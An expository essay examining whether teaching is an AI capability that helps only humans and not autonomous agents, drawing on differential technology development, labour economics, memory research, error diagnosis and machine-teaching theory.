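# Is teaching people an AI capability that only serves people?

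## What it would mean for teaching to serve only people

An AI system can help a person do something, as when a chatbot explains fractions to a child, or it can do the thing itself, as when an agent spends the night finding and repairing faults in a company's software. The second is usually called autonomous operation, which means pursuing a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Most advances in AI improve both, since a model that reasons better about software will usually explain it better too. People who want AI to strengthen human beings rather than replace them therefore have a reason to look for exceptions, which would be capabilities that are very useful to a human user but of no use to an autonomous agent.

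Teaching looks unusual among AI capabilities because it seems to serve only people. Teaching means acting so that a learner can later do or understand something without the teacher, and a good teacher works around people's misconceptions and the quirks of human memory and attention. An agent working alone would seem to have no use for knowing that people forget most of a lesson within days. Hardly anyone has defended the strict claim that teaching serves only people in print. Its motivation comes from two related debates, one about the order in which technologies arrive and one about how AI affects human work.

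### Differential development

Differential development means deliberately advancing some technologies before others because of their expected effects on safety or welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked it up into a principle for research funders and regulators. (They renamed it in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).)

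In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to suppress technologies from margarine to nerve gas and finds that none fully succeeded. Bans tend to fail when people badly want the technology and can develop it cheaply and in secret. If a dangerous technology will probably arrive anyway, we can still influence what is already in place when it does. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology worth developing sooner. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk.

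An AI tutor fits none of these neatly. One could call it a substitute if a firm trains its electricians instead of buying an agent to do their work, or a defence if better-informed people are harder for AI to mislead. William MacAskill makes something like the defensive case in *International AI projects and differential AI development*, a 2026 note for the research organisation Forethought. He would restrict AI that can automate AI research and encourage AI that helps society cope with rapid change, including "AI for rapid education and tuition". He does not say that such AI would be useless to autonomous systems, and he worries that third parties could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. Much of the strict claim's appeal is that a capability agents could not use would not add to that danger.

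Some reasons for caution apply to AI applications in general, not just teaching. Sandberg thinks differential development works best for technologies with direct, predictable effects and worst for general-purpose ones, and language models are among the most general-purpose technologies. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that advancing one application can speed up AI as a whole. This effect should be small for an application at the edge of the field, such as a negotiation tool, and come mostly through hype and investment, but it could be large for automated research. The effort may also make little difference if companies would have built the same application anyway.

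### Augmentation and automation

The economists' version of the worry is about power as much as safety. Augmentation means using AI to increase what a person can do, rather than to do the work without them. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that when machines augment people, people "remain indispensable for value creation" and so keep their bargaining power, in politics as well as in wages, but that they lose this power when machines replicate what they already do. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw a similar contrast between "machine usefulness" and "machine intelligence", which MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?* summarises.

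None of this requires a capability that only people can use, and the fullest recent statement of the position comes close to denying that one is needed. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They say that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" and describe it as a way of using existing technology. They compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that prompts and advises custodial workers, with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technologically, and attribute the difference to intention.

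Other economists doubt that it is useful to distinguish augmenting from automating. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, point out that automating one task can augment people in their other tasks and in whole jobs. In his own response to the 2026 paper, Gans complained that he still did not know what pro-worker AI was after reading it. Teaching illustrates the difficulty, because a tutor that augments the pupil may automate part of the schoolteacher's job. Whether teaching serves only people is a narrower question than whether it is good for every worker. It is about what an autonomous AI system could gain from the same capability.

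### A person who cannot read a circuit diagram

Suppose a pump in a workshop will not start. Its control box has a circuit diagram inside the door. The person standing there cannot read the diagram, but the AI on their phone can.

The AI might only instruct, which means telling someone what to do so that a task gets done, whether or not they learn from it. It tells the person which two screws to touch with the meter's probes, asks for the reading, and says what to do next. A dozen steps later, the pump runs, but the person understands the diagram no better than before.

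The AI might also persuade a person who wants to call an electrician to buy a new relay (an electrically operated switch) instead. Persuasion succeeds if it gets someone to believe or choose something, even if the old relay was fine.

The AI might instead teach the person to read the wiring diagram. It explains that the lines show connections, not the actual routes of the wires, and has the person trace a path from the supply to the motor. Then it gives them a different diagram to work through without help. The teaching has worked if, when another machine stops next month and the phone has no signal, the person can read that machine's diagram alone.

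A single remark can both teach and instruct, but the distinction matters because an AI agent without hands can use instructions to get people to act for it. If "teaching" includes such instruction, the definition alone settles the question. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics that illustrate the difference. The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through cameras on the worker's hard hat and directs even uncertified technicians, who serve as its eyes and hands until its developers can replace them with robots. AMT Liftoff lets experienced aeroplane mechanics practise on simulated spacecraft until they can enter a new trade. The AMT Assistant does some of both, recommending tests and procedures on the job and generating practice cases. All three tools are hypothetical, as are the field trials described for the Assistant, so they clarify the options but aren't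 evidence of which ones work.

### Five parts of teaching

Teaching is a bundle, and whether it serves only people may depend on which part of the bundle one is looking at. Five parts are enough for the purpose:

- Subject knowledge. The AI has to be able to read the diagram itself and know what a relay does.
- Diagnosis of errors. The person says that the current gets used up before it reaches the motor. The AI has to infer what belief lies behind that answer, which is harder than marking it wrong.
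- A learner model, meaning the teacher's representation of what the learner knows, gets wrong, remembers and can absorb. This person understands switches, mixes up relays and fuses, and met the relay symbol on Monday but will probably have lost it by Friday.
- Choice of the next step. It could be a question, an easier diagram, a harder one, or a break.
- Explanation. Comparing current with water going round a closed loop of pipe may help someone who has done some plumbing, and be useless to someone who has not.

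Real tools combine these parts in different ways. The electrical company Schneider Electric built an assistant that takes pictures of faulty equipment, matches them against a database of documented problems and suggests steps for the technician. It has plenty of subject knowledge, but it diagnoses the machine rather than the technician. The classroom aid that Acemoglu and colleagues describe diagnoses pupils. It uses short quizzes to identify what each pupil finds difficult, then proposes groups and lesson plans, which the teacher is free to ignore. It covers diagnosis, a learner model and the next step, but leaves most of the explaining to the teacher.

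Subject knowledge is not specific to people, since a pump's wiring is the same whoever reads the diagram. The teacher's model of the learner is the part of teaching most likely to be specific to people. But the contents of that model, such as how fast people forget, are distinct from the general skill of keeping track of what someone else knows.

### Three strengths of the claim

A capability helps an autonomous system if it makes the system better at pursuing its goal without a person directing each step. Teaching can do this in use, when an agent teaches a person, another model or itself, or in training, when learning to teach makes a model better at something else. The claim that teaching serves only people has three versions, which differ in strength and need very different evidence. This division does not come from the literature.

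The strict claim is that no part of teaching helps an autonomous system. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and subject knowledge is one, since an agent that repairs pumps has to read circuit diagrams. A defender can reply that subject knowledge is what gets taught, not part of the teaching, and limit the claim to the other four parts. An experiment would refute this narrower claim if training a model to diagnose pupils' errors made it better at catching mistakes in its own long tasks. So would evidence that an agent used a teacher's skills to brief its subagents, the agents it starts to carry out parts of a task.

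The partial claim is compatible with all that, since it holds only that the human-specific parts of teaching give an autonomous system nothing. It would be refuted if something built around human weaknesses, such as a review schedule timed to human forgetting or a catalogue of common misconceptions, improved an autonomous system. Such a case might be found among agents that work with people, or in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In distillation, too, the teacher may do better by fitting its lessons to the student. The partial claim would also fail if nobody could isolate a part of teaching that is specific to people, because it would then apply to nothing.

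The comparative claim is that teaching helps people more than it helps autonomous systems, even if those systems also gain something. This version matters most for differential development, which concerns relative timing and doesn't require that agents gain nothing. It is also the most awkward to test, because one has to measure both gains from the same piece of work. A training run intended to produce a better tutor would count against the claim if the resulting model completed many more tasks on its own while its pupils learned no more than before. Unlike the other two versions, the comparative claim can also fail because people don't benefit, as when an AI tutor leaves them with no lasting skill.

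### Assisted performance, unaided learning and the standard deviation

Lasting skill is easy to confuse with assisted performance, which is how well a learner does while the AI is available. Unaided learning is how well the learner does later without it. Harvard Business Review's *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI* compares AI tools to steroids, sneakers and coaches. Steroids lift performance now but leave the athlete worse off in the long term, good running shoes make the runner more productive, and a coach improves the runner's own ability. All three can look alike on race day, but only the coach is teaching in the sense that matters for the claim.

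In the circuit diagram example, with invented numbers, people using the AI might answer 90% of questions correctly. A week later, without it, they answer 40% correctly, while a comparison group who studied from a textbook answers 60%. The AI improved their assisted performance, but they learned less than they would have from the textbook. An AI that merely dictated the answers could have produced the same 90%. This is why workplace reports seldom provide evidence about teaching. Acemoglu and colleagues relay a report that engineers using Schneider's tool halved their average time for completing maintenance reports, which is a gain in assisted performance but doesn't show whether any engineer learned anything. Measuring learning requires randomly assigning learners to have the AI or not, then testing both groups without it on problems they have not seen, preferably after a delay.

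Tutoring trials usually report the result in standard deviations, abbreviated SD, a unit based on how widely scores vary among learners:

effect in SD = (average score with the AI − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores

If the comparison group averages 60 points out of 100, the group that had the AI averages 63, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15, the effect is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would lift a learner from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. An effect of 0.5 SD would lift the same learner to about the 69th percentile, and 1 SD to about the 84th. A minus sign means the group with the AI did worse.

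Measuring effects in standard deviations lets one compare trials that used different tests, but the result also depends on who was tested and how. The same three-point difference counts as 0.4 SD in a selective school where the standard deviation is only 7.5, although nobody there learned more. A test written to match the lessons closely will usually show a bigger effect than a broad examination. Precision depends on the number of learners. With 100 in each group, random variation puts a margin of nearly 0.3 SD on either side of the estimate, so a measured effect of 0.2 SD is compatible with no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.09 SD. Trials that randomise whole classes instead of individuals generally need more learners for the same precision.

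The comparative claim is also hard to test because a gain of 0.2 SD describes learners relative to other learners, while agents are usually measured by the share of tasks they complete or the length of task they can manage. There is no way to convert between these measures, so a larger number for agents than for pupils would not by itself show which of them gained more.

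## The case that teaching people is useful only to people

The strongest version of the claim is that teaching techniques built around human forgetting, limited attention and misconceptions are useless to an AI system working without people, and would often hinder it.

The published position closest to this one is in Bharat Chandar's *Learning is Augmentation*, which calls learning perhaps the most important form of human augmentation because it widens the range of tasks a worker can do. Chandar leaves open whether developers can make AI better at assisting workers without also making it better at replacing them. He wants more investment in AI for learning because he expects it to be worthwhile either way. He does not go as far as saying that an agent would have no use for a tutor's skills. That claim depends on what the skills consist of.

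### Forgetting and spaced practice

*A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning* (Settles and Meeder, 2016) describes how the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory on strings of meaningless syllables in the 1880s. He could recite 12-syllable sequences accurately after a day of cramming, but he did about as well with half the practice when he spread it over three days. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. People do better still if the gaps between sessions gradually lengthen.

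Settles and Meeder write Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve as a formula:

recall = 2^(−t/h)

Here recall is the probability that the learner remembers an item, t is the time since they last practised it, and h is the half-life of the memory, the time that probability takes to halve. Suppose the person with the broken pump learned the relay symbol on Monday and the memory has a half-life of two days. Their chance of remembering it is 2^(−2/2), or 50%, on Wednesday and 2^(−4/2), or 25%, on Friday.

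A tutor can improve on this by asking about the symbol before the person forgets it. Duolingo's *how we learn how you learn* describes a version of Sebastian Leitner's flashcard system in which a correct answer doubles the half-life and a wrong one halves it. If the tutor asks on Tuesday, the chance of recall is 2^(−1/2), or about 71%. If the person answers correctly, the half-life becomes four days, so the chance of recall does not drop to 71% again until Thursday, when the tutor asks again. Another correct answer raises the half-life to eight days, and on Friday the person has a 92% chance of remembering the symbol instead of 25%. As long as they keep answering correctly, the next two reviews can come after gaps of four days and then eight.

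Real memories are harder to predict. Settles and Meeder used 12.9 million practice records from the language app Duolingo to estimate half-lives from each learner's history. On records held back for testing, their predictions of recall missed by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Leitner rule missed by 0.24. The Leitner rule did worse than predicting the average recall rate every time, which requires no model of the learner and would have missed by 0.18. Both methods were barely better than chance at ranking which words a learner would forget. The evidence that spacing works is much stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule.

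An agent has no need of a timetable. It can save the relay symbol to a file and read it back unchanged a year later. (Whether spaced review helps in training a language model is a separate question.)

### Working memory and worked examples

People can also hold very little in mind at once. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that new information stays in short-term memory for about 15 to 20 seconds unless a person rehearses it, and that psychologists have lowered their estimate of short-term memory's capacity from about seven chunks to about four. A chunk is whatever the person already knows as a single unit. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who could not silently rehearse remembered about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or a pair of words they had learned together. Those who knew the pairs could therefore hold twice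 as many words. Likewise, a circuit diagram that looks like thirty separate symbols to a beginner may be five familiar sub-circuits to an electrician.

Cognitive load theory, which dates from the 1980s, applies this limit to teaching. As *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* summarises the theory, intrinsic load comes from the material and extraneous load from how it is presented. The two add up, and people learn less when the total exceeds their working memory. If the key to the circuit symbols is on a separate sheet, for example, the beginner has to remember each symbol while looking it up. Printing the labels next to the symbols removes that burden without making the circuit any simpler.

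The best-known technique to come out of the theory is the worked example, which shows a problem together with each step of its solution. For the equation 3(x − 2) + 4 = 19, the page might show:

- Subtract 4 from both sides: 3(x − 2) = 15
- Divide both sides by 3: x − 2 = 5
- Add 2 to both sides: x = 7

A beginner working on the equation without guidance could try 5, then 6, then 7, and get the right answer without learning how to undo the operations. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* describes this as the usual trouble with unguided problem-solving. Learners fall back on weak strategies that may well solve the problem but are unlikely to help them learn a method for the next one.

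*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies and found that worked examples improved performance by an average of 0.48 SD. That is a large effect for such an easy change, but it depends on the learner. *Beyond Problem-Solving* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which methods that help beginners become less useful, or even harmful, as the learner's knowledge grows. A tutor therefore has to know when to switch from showing solutions to setting problems.

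A person can hold only about four new things in mind at once, while a language model can take in a whole manual, though it also has a limit on how much text it can use at once. A lesson that spares the reader's working memory by introducing the relay on one page and the fuse on the next only makes the agent's input longer.

### Working out what a pupil believes

Pupils sometimes get wrong answers by consistently following a wrong method. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191. When a column came to ten or more, he wrote the 1 he should have carried and dropped the units digit. His teacher believed for much of the school year that his errors were random. Brown and colleagues called such systematic errors "bugs", a term borrowed from programming.

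Another of their pupils, Max, subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253 instead of 153, because in each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. His instructor tells him that he borrowed from the 4 in the hundreds column and forgot to reduce it to 3. Max never borrowed, so he has no idea what the instructor is talking about and concludes that he must be stupid.

The instructor's mistake was reasonable, since both bugs produce 253. They coincide because the digits in the middle column, 3 and 8, happen to differ by five. Max works out 8 − 3 = 5, while a pupil who borrows works out 13 − 8 = 5. A tutor who notices this can set a second problem in which the digits differ by some other amount:

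| Problem | Correct answer | Takes smaller digit from larger | Borrows but does not reduce the next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 437 − 284 | 153 | 253 | 253 |
| 437 − 264 | 173 | 233 | 273 |

If Max answers 233, the tutor has good reason to think he takes the smaller digit from the larger, but the answer could also come from a slip or a third bug. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) attributes a bug to a pupil only when the bug reproduces the pupil's answers to an entire test, digit for digit.

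They also explain where the two bugs come from, which affects what the tutor should do next. Max may have no rule for borrowing, so when the top digit in a column is too small, he gets stuck and improvises by swapping the digits. Other pupils who get stuck at the same place leave a blank or write zero. A pupil who borrows without reducing the next digit has left out a step but never gets stuck, so has no reason to suspect anything is wrong. The instructor's advice would have suited that pupil.

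These misconceptions are less stable than they sound. Researchers found 76 subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils, but *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) reports that a bug can disappear or turn into another in the middle of a test. VanLehn attributes this to the pupil patching the same gap in different ways. The faulty procedure underneath persists, so a tutor should record in its learner model that Max cannot borrow, and expect his errors to vary.

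Diagnosing a pupil's errors is a separate skill from doing arithmetic. Brown and colleagues had 24 trainee teachers spend about an hour and a half with BUGGY, a program that simulated a pupil with a bug. The trainees correctly explained 55 of 168 patterned sets of errors before the session and 75 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice. But the trainees could presumably all subtract, and they still missed more than half of the patterns after the session.

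An agent that needs to compute 437 − 284 can run a line of code. It may make its own mistakes, but they are unlikely to appear in a catalogue of the mistakes schoolchildren make when borrowing in subtraction.

### Why good teaching slows the work

Someone who only wanted the answer would not spend time on any of this. The problem 437 − 264 is no use to someone who only needs the answer to 437 − 284. Asking the pump's owner to recall the relay symbol takes longer than showing it again. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties", conditions of practice that make learners slower or less accurate now but help them remember and use the material later.

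Withholding an answer is the clearest example. In *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively*, Stilerman, Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe BungoBot, a tutor they built for a graduate seminar in premodern Japanese literature at Stanford. It avoids translating the assigned texts and gives hints about the form of a word instead of correcting the student. One sample instruction for such a tutor is to send students to a dictionary instead of immediately telling them the answer, even when they repeatedly guess wrong about how a verb conjugates. Stilerman and colleagues argue that commercial chatbots, trained as assistants, inform people better than they educate them, and that a tutor has to unlearn the habit of explaining everything.

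An agent that needed the Japanese text in English would simply translate it, and one that needed the pump fixed would dictate the repair. Suppose dictating the repair takes 10 minutes and teaching the person to do it takes 40. An agent rewarded for each working pump could finish six an hour by dictating, or one and a half by teaching. By its own measure, it would be right to drop the hints, the pauses for recall and the practice diagrams.

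Still, good teaching doesn't have to be slow. A worked example gives away the whole answer, and beginners learn from it. Barbieri and colleagues also found that worked examples helped less when students were prompted to explain the steps to themselves, though one might expect that extra effort to help. Part of the skill of teaching is knowing which difficulties are desirable for which learner, and on this view an agent working alone could do without that part too.

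### The argument in five premises

Nobody seems to have published the full argument. It needs five premises. The first is a definition, and the rest are at least partly empirical.

1. Teaching, unlike instructing, leaves a learner able to do something later without the teacher. (Definition)
2. What separates good from bad teaching of people is largely how well it fits human forgetting, working memory and misconceptions. (Empirical)
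3. An AI system working without people deals with no learner that has those limits, whether the learner is itself or another AI system. (Empirical)
4. Where a limit is absent, techniques that exist to get round it do not help the system finish its task, and usually slow it down. (Partly logic, partly empirical)
5. Learning to teach people does not make a model better at anything else that it does alone. (Empirical)

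If all five premises hold, the parts of teaching that fit human limits serve only people. The conclusion cannot be broader because the second premise is qualified by "largely" and because agents also need subject knowledge. The argument therefore supports the partial claim but not the strict one.

The evidence on spacing, worked examples and bugs mostly concerns the second premise, and supports it well. The third premise is weaker, because language models benefit from examples too. Stilerman and colleagues recommend putting a few sample inputs and outputs into a model's instructions. A defender can reply that such examples mainly show the model what kind of output the user wants, and that their benefit has nothing to do with a four-chunk memory. That may be right, but then at least one teaching technique still works on machines, though for a different reason than it works on people.

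The fourth premise is most likely to hold for one-off jobs. A system that will need the same learner again next week might make up the 40 minutes. If that learner is a person, the case falls outside the argument, which covers only systems working without people. If the learner is another AI system, the argument depends on the third premise.

The fifth premise has the least support. Chandar observes that new models beat their predecessors on nearly every test at once, and worries that better assistance will bring better automation. This doesn't show that training a tutor improves an agent, since each new model differs from the last in many ways. But it makes it hard to assume that tutoring skill won't carry over to other tasks.

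### Why not just copy the file?

An obvious objection to the third premise is that agents share knowledge with other agents, so even a system without people has someone to teach. Suppose one agent discovers that the manufacturer's diagram of the pump swaps the labels on two of the relay's contacts. It can write a note in a shared file, or copy the entire record of the job into another agent's context, the text a language model works from. The second agent can then use the discovery straight away.

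This example supports the claim, though it looks like a counterexample. The first agent only had to copy a file. It did not have to work out what the second believed about relays, hold back the answer, or return on Thursday to check that the second had absorbed it. If agents can pass on what they know this way, they have little reason to acquire a teacher's skills, even when they have plenty to share. If the person in the workshop were given the same file, they would still have to understand it, connect it with what they already know, and remember it when their phone has no signal. The second agent may not have learned anything in that sense either, since it might not manage without the file, but that doesn't matter as long as it can open the file whenever it needs to.

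The reply holds only if the copied record gives the second agent what it needs. The record of a long job may be more than that agent can use, or may leave out something the first agent took for granted. Someone then has to decide what the second agent needs to know. An agent making that decision could use some of a teacher's judgement about what another mind is missing, though it would still have no use for knowing that people forget a symbol within days.

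## The case that teaching is one skill with a replaceable learner model

An agent needs to teach mainly when it cannot copy its notes directly to the learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She cannot put that knowledge directly into a student's mind, so she has to choose which rocks to show and rely on the student to draw the right conclusion.

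The student could also be a computer program that learns from labelled examples, and whoever chose its examples would face the same problem. This suggests that teaching is one general skill, finding a good lesson for a given learner, and that the learner model can be replaced. Replacing a model of a person with a model of a program would let the same skill produce lessons for programs. Zhu and colleagues say that the mathematics is the same in both cases, though the applications can look quite different. They do not discuss whether teaching serves only people.

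### Lessons as an optimisation problem

Machine learning starts from examples and works out a rule. In machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, presents as the inverse problem, the teacher already knows the rule and looks for the examples from which a particular learner would work it out. Zhu calls the teacher Tina and the student Steve. Tina's problem is to choose the lesson D that makes this sum as small as possible:

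risk(A(D)) + η × effort(D)

- θ* (theta star) is the target, meaning whatever Tina wants Steve to learn.
- D is the training set, the examples that make up the lesson.
- A is Steve's learning algorithm, the procedure by which he gets from a lesson to a conclusion.
- A(D) is what Steve concludes from lesson D.
- Risk measures how far A(D) is from θ*, for instance as the squared difference between them.
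- Effort is the cost of the lesson, which could simply be the number of examples.
- η (eta) is the weight Tina puts on keeping the lesson cheap.

The best lesson depends on A. Suppose Tina wants Steve to learn that y always equals x, a line through zero with a slope of 1. If Steve draws the line through zero that best fits his examples, a single example with x = 1 and y = 1 is enough. But Steve might use ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero to reduce the effect of noise in the data. If the strength of that pull is 1, he calculates the slope as xy ÷ (x² + 1), and the same example teaches him a slope of ½. To teach him a slope of 1 with a single example, Tina has to use a false one, such as x = 1 and y = 2. If the pull is really 2, that false example teaches him a slope of ⅔. Zhu and colleagues, who give a version of this example, note that lying to students may raise ethical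 questions in education.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, had earlier studied a teacher who does not know A and assumes only that the student is consistent, meaning it never holds a belief that contradicts the examples so far. They defined the teaching dimension of a set of possible ideas as the fewest examples a teacher needs to pin down the hardest idea in the set.

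Suppose a tray holds 100 fuses, at most one of which has blown. Showing someone fuse 37 is enough to teach them that it has blown. But teaching them that none has blown requires showing all 100, because after 99 good fuses the last could still be bad. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, even though all but one of the 101 possible ideas can be taught with a single example. Goldman and Kearns use a case with this structure to show that a very simple set of ideas can be hard to teach.

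They require the lesson to work on any consistent student partly to rule out collusion. Otherwise, teacher and student could agree in advance that showing fuse 12 stands for idea number 12, whatever state the fuse is in. Two programs might sensibly use such a code, but they would be copying the file again instead of teaching. Later work returned to particular learners. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) calculated the teaching dimension for ridge regression and two other common algorithms.

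### Teaching a cut-off on a line

Suppose Steve has to learn to sort objects by length, on a scale from 0 to 1. Objects of length 0.5 or more count as long, and the rest count as short. Tina wants his cut-off to be within ε = 0.001 of the true one.

If Steve learns from random examples, he can only narrow the cut-off to somewhere between the longest short object and the shortest long object he has seen. With n examples, that gap is about 1/n wide, so he needs roughly 1/ε examples to reach an error of ε, or about 1,000 for an error of 0.001.

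He does much better with active learning, where he chooses objects himself and asks for their labels. Each time, he asks about the middle of the gap, which halves it, so ten questions shrink it about a thousandfold.

Tina needs only two examples. She shows the student an object of length 0.499 and calls it short, then one of length 0.501 and calls it long. Any student who is consistent with both examples must put the cut-off between those lengths, so he cannot be wrong by more than 0.001. If she wanted a thousand times more precision, she would still need only two objects, but with lengths closer together.

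Now suppose Tina knows that Steve is a maximum-margin learner, meaning he puts the cut-off exactly halfway between the nearest short and long examples. Her two objects now teach him 0.5 exactly, but so would objects of length 0.3 and 0.7, or any other pair the same distance on either side of the cut-off. The examples had to be close together only because she did not know where in the gap he would put the cut-off.

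### A learner who consults only a few memories

People do not learn cut-offs like this. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, put a model of human categorisation in place of A. In the model, a person judges a new line by comparing it with lines they remember, and the closer a remembered line is in length, the more it counts:

probability of answering "long" = L^γ ÷ (L^γ + S^γ)

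L is the new line's total similarity to the remembered long lines, and S is its total similarity to the short ones. Both include a constant for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much memory the person can draw on when deciding. Patil and colleagues estimated it at about 4.8 from an earlier experiment with people, and made it ten times larger for a comparison learner with nearly unlimited capacity.

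A low γ makes the judgement noisy. Suppose a person has studied ten short lines of length 0.435 and ten long ones of 0.565, then sees a line of length 0.9. The line is plainly long, but not much more similar to one group than to the other. With the estimated values, the formula gives the person only a 67% chance of answering correctly, while the learner with more capacity would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If the person had studied lines clustered around 0.13 and 0.87, their chance would rise to 98%.

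Patil and colleagues had a computer search for the best 20 training lines for each learner. For the limited learner, it put ten lines around 0.13 and ten around 0.87, well away from the cut-off. For the learner with more capacity, many different lessons tied for best, and they picked two of them. One clustered the lines close to the cut-off and the other spread them evenly along the scale. They also made random lessons by drawing lines from the whole range. The categories overlapped, so a line near the middle could have either label, and even a perfect learner would get 21.6% of test answers wrong. The model predicted these error rates:

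| Training lines | Limited learner | Learner with more capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered far from the cut-off | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clustered near the cut-off | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

They then randomly assigned 600 people, recruited online, to one of the four lessons. Each person sorted 20 lines with feedback after every answer, then 60 more without feedback as a test. Zhu reports that people who had studied the far clusters scored 72.5% on the test, against 69.8% for those who had studied random lines. The difference is statistically significant but small. It was much larger during training, when agreement with the ideal answer was 89.9% against 65.2%, presumably because very short and very long lines are easy to sort.

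People who studied the lines clustered near the cut-off did worse than people who studied random lines, even though the clustered lines were an ideal lesson for the learner with more capacity. A teacher who mistook people for that kind of learner could have harmed them with a lesson it calculated to be optimal. It could also have chosen the evenly spread lines by luck, since it had no reason to prefer the clustered ones, and people did about as well with the spread lines as with the lesson designed for them.

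NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, also published the paper's reviews and the authors' reply. One reviewer objected that the search had assumed its own conclusion because it could only consider idealised lessons, the psychologists' term for training sets that play down ambiguous cases. Every line in these lessons had the label for its side of the cut-off, whereas people given random lines sometimes saw a fairly long line labelled short. The reviewer concluded that the comparison did not show idealised lessons to be the best ones for people. Another reviewer called random examples "a pretty low bar".

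Patil and colleagues replied that moving examples away from the cut-off is another way to idealise, and that the search had arrived at this on its own. They are right. The near clusters, far clusters and spread lines all had clean labels, so clean labels cannot explain why people did worst with the near clusters. But the objection weakens the comparison of 72.5% with 69.8%, because the two lessons differed in both labels and placement.

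### What changes when A changes

People who teach also avoid ambiguous cases at first. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first arranged photographs of objects from least to most graspable, then showed the robot as few as they thought necessary. (The robot was not learning anything.) Nobody started near the boundary between graspable and not graspable. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, and six with the least.

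Starting with extreme objects is wasteful for a student who already knows that graspability is what matters. Khan and colleagues show that it makes sense for a student who might think the answer depends on colour or age. They assume that the student picks at random among all the rules that fit the examples so far. Two objects close to the boundary leave few rules about graspability but plenty about irrelevant features. Two extreme objects leave many more rules about graspability, so the student is more likely to pick a rule about the right feature, even if it is inaccurate.

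With the boundary at 0.5, the best first pair of examples is at about 0.06 and 0.94 when there are nine irrelevant features, and at about 0.01 and 0.99 when there are 99. As the student rules out the irrelevant features, the best examples move towards the boundary.

The same target therefore calls for very different lessons:

| Learner | Good lesson for a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Any consistent learner | 0.499 and 0.501 |
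| Maximum-margin learner | Any pair at equal distances from 0.5 |
| Learner with nine irrelevant features to rule out | Start at about 0.06 and 0.94, then move inwards |
| Person who consults few memories, given 20 examples | Ten around 0.13 and ten around 0.87 |

In each case, the teacher works out what the learner would conclude from each possible lesson and chooses the best one. On this view, only the learner model is specific to people, and the search for a lesson is general. Even simple versions of that search are difficult, with no known method that is fast in every case.

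Khan and colleagues' result also suggests that techniques fitted to human limits may be useful to machines. A preference for clear examples suits a program with perfect memory that does not yet know which feature to look at, even though the preference seems to be a concession to human memory. Before concluding that a technique serves only people, one would have to check that no other kind of learner has a weakness it addresses.

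An autonomous system could use the general part of the skill even with no person to teach. Zhu and colleagues describe a spam filter that keeps adjusting its cut-off based on the mail it receives. An attacker who knows how the filter learns can send emails designed to move the cut-off until spam gets through. The attacker has the same problem as Tina, with the filter in Steve's place. If choosing examples for a learner counts as teaching, this attack refutes the strict claim that no part of teaching helps an autonomous system. It doesn't refute the partial claim, because the attack doesn't depend on how people learn.

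### Guessing how a person learns

Replacing A is easy when the learner is a simple algorithm, since one can read A from the code, but for a person one has to guess it. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) calls it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that a teacher knows how a human student learns. According to the paper, teachers instead have expert judgement and records of past students, which are often incomplete and noisy.

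Patil and colleagues had an unusually easy case. Their lines differed only in length, psychologists already had a good model of how people sort such items, and an earlier experiment supplied the numbers for it. Even then, they modelled one average person and did not tailor lessons to individuals.

Applying a similar model to teaching rock types was harder, because psychologists first needed "extensive work" to find out how people see rocks, according to *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They identified eight dimensions along which people judge rocks to be alike. In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues then used the model to look for the best rocks to teach with. It correctly predicted that people would classify new rocks better after seeing a broad range of examples than after concentrating on a few. But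 the results also departed systematically from its predictions, and the study is subtitled "a work in progress". Tight clusters of examples had worked well for lines, so a model of how people learn one subject may be of little use for choosing lessons in another.

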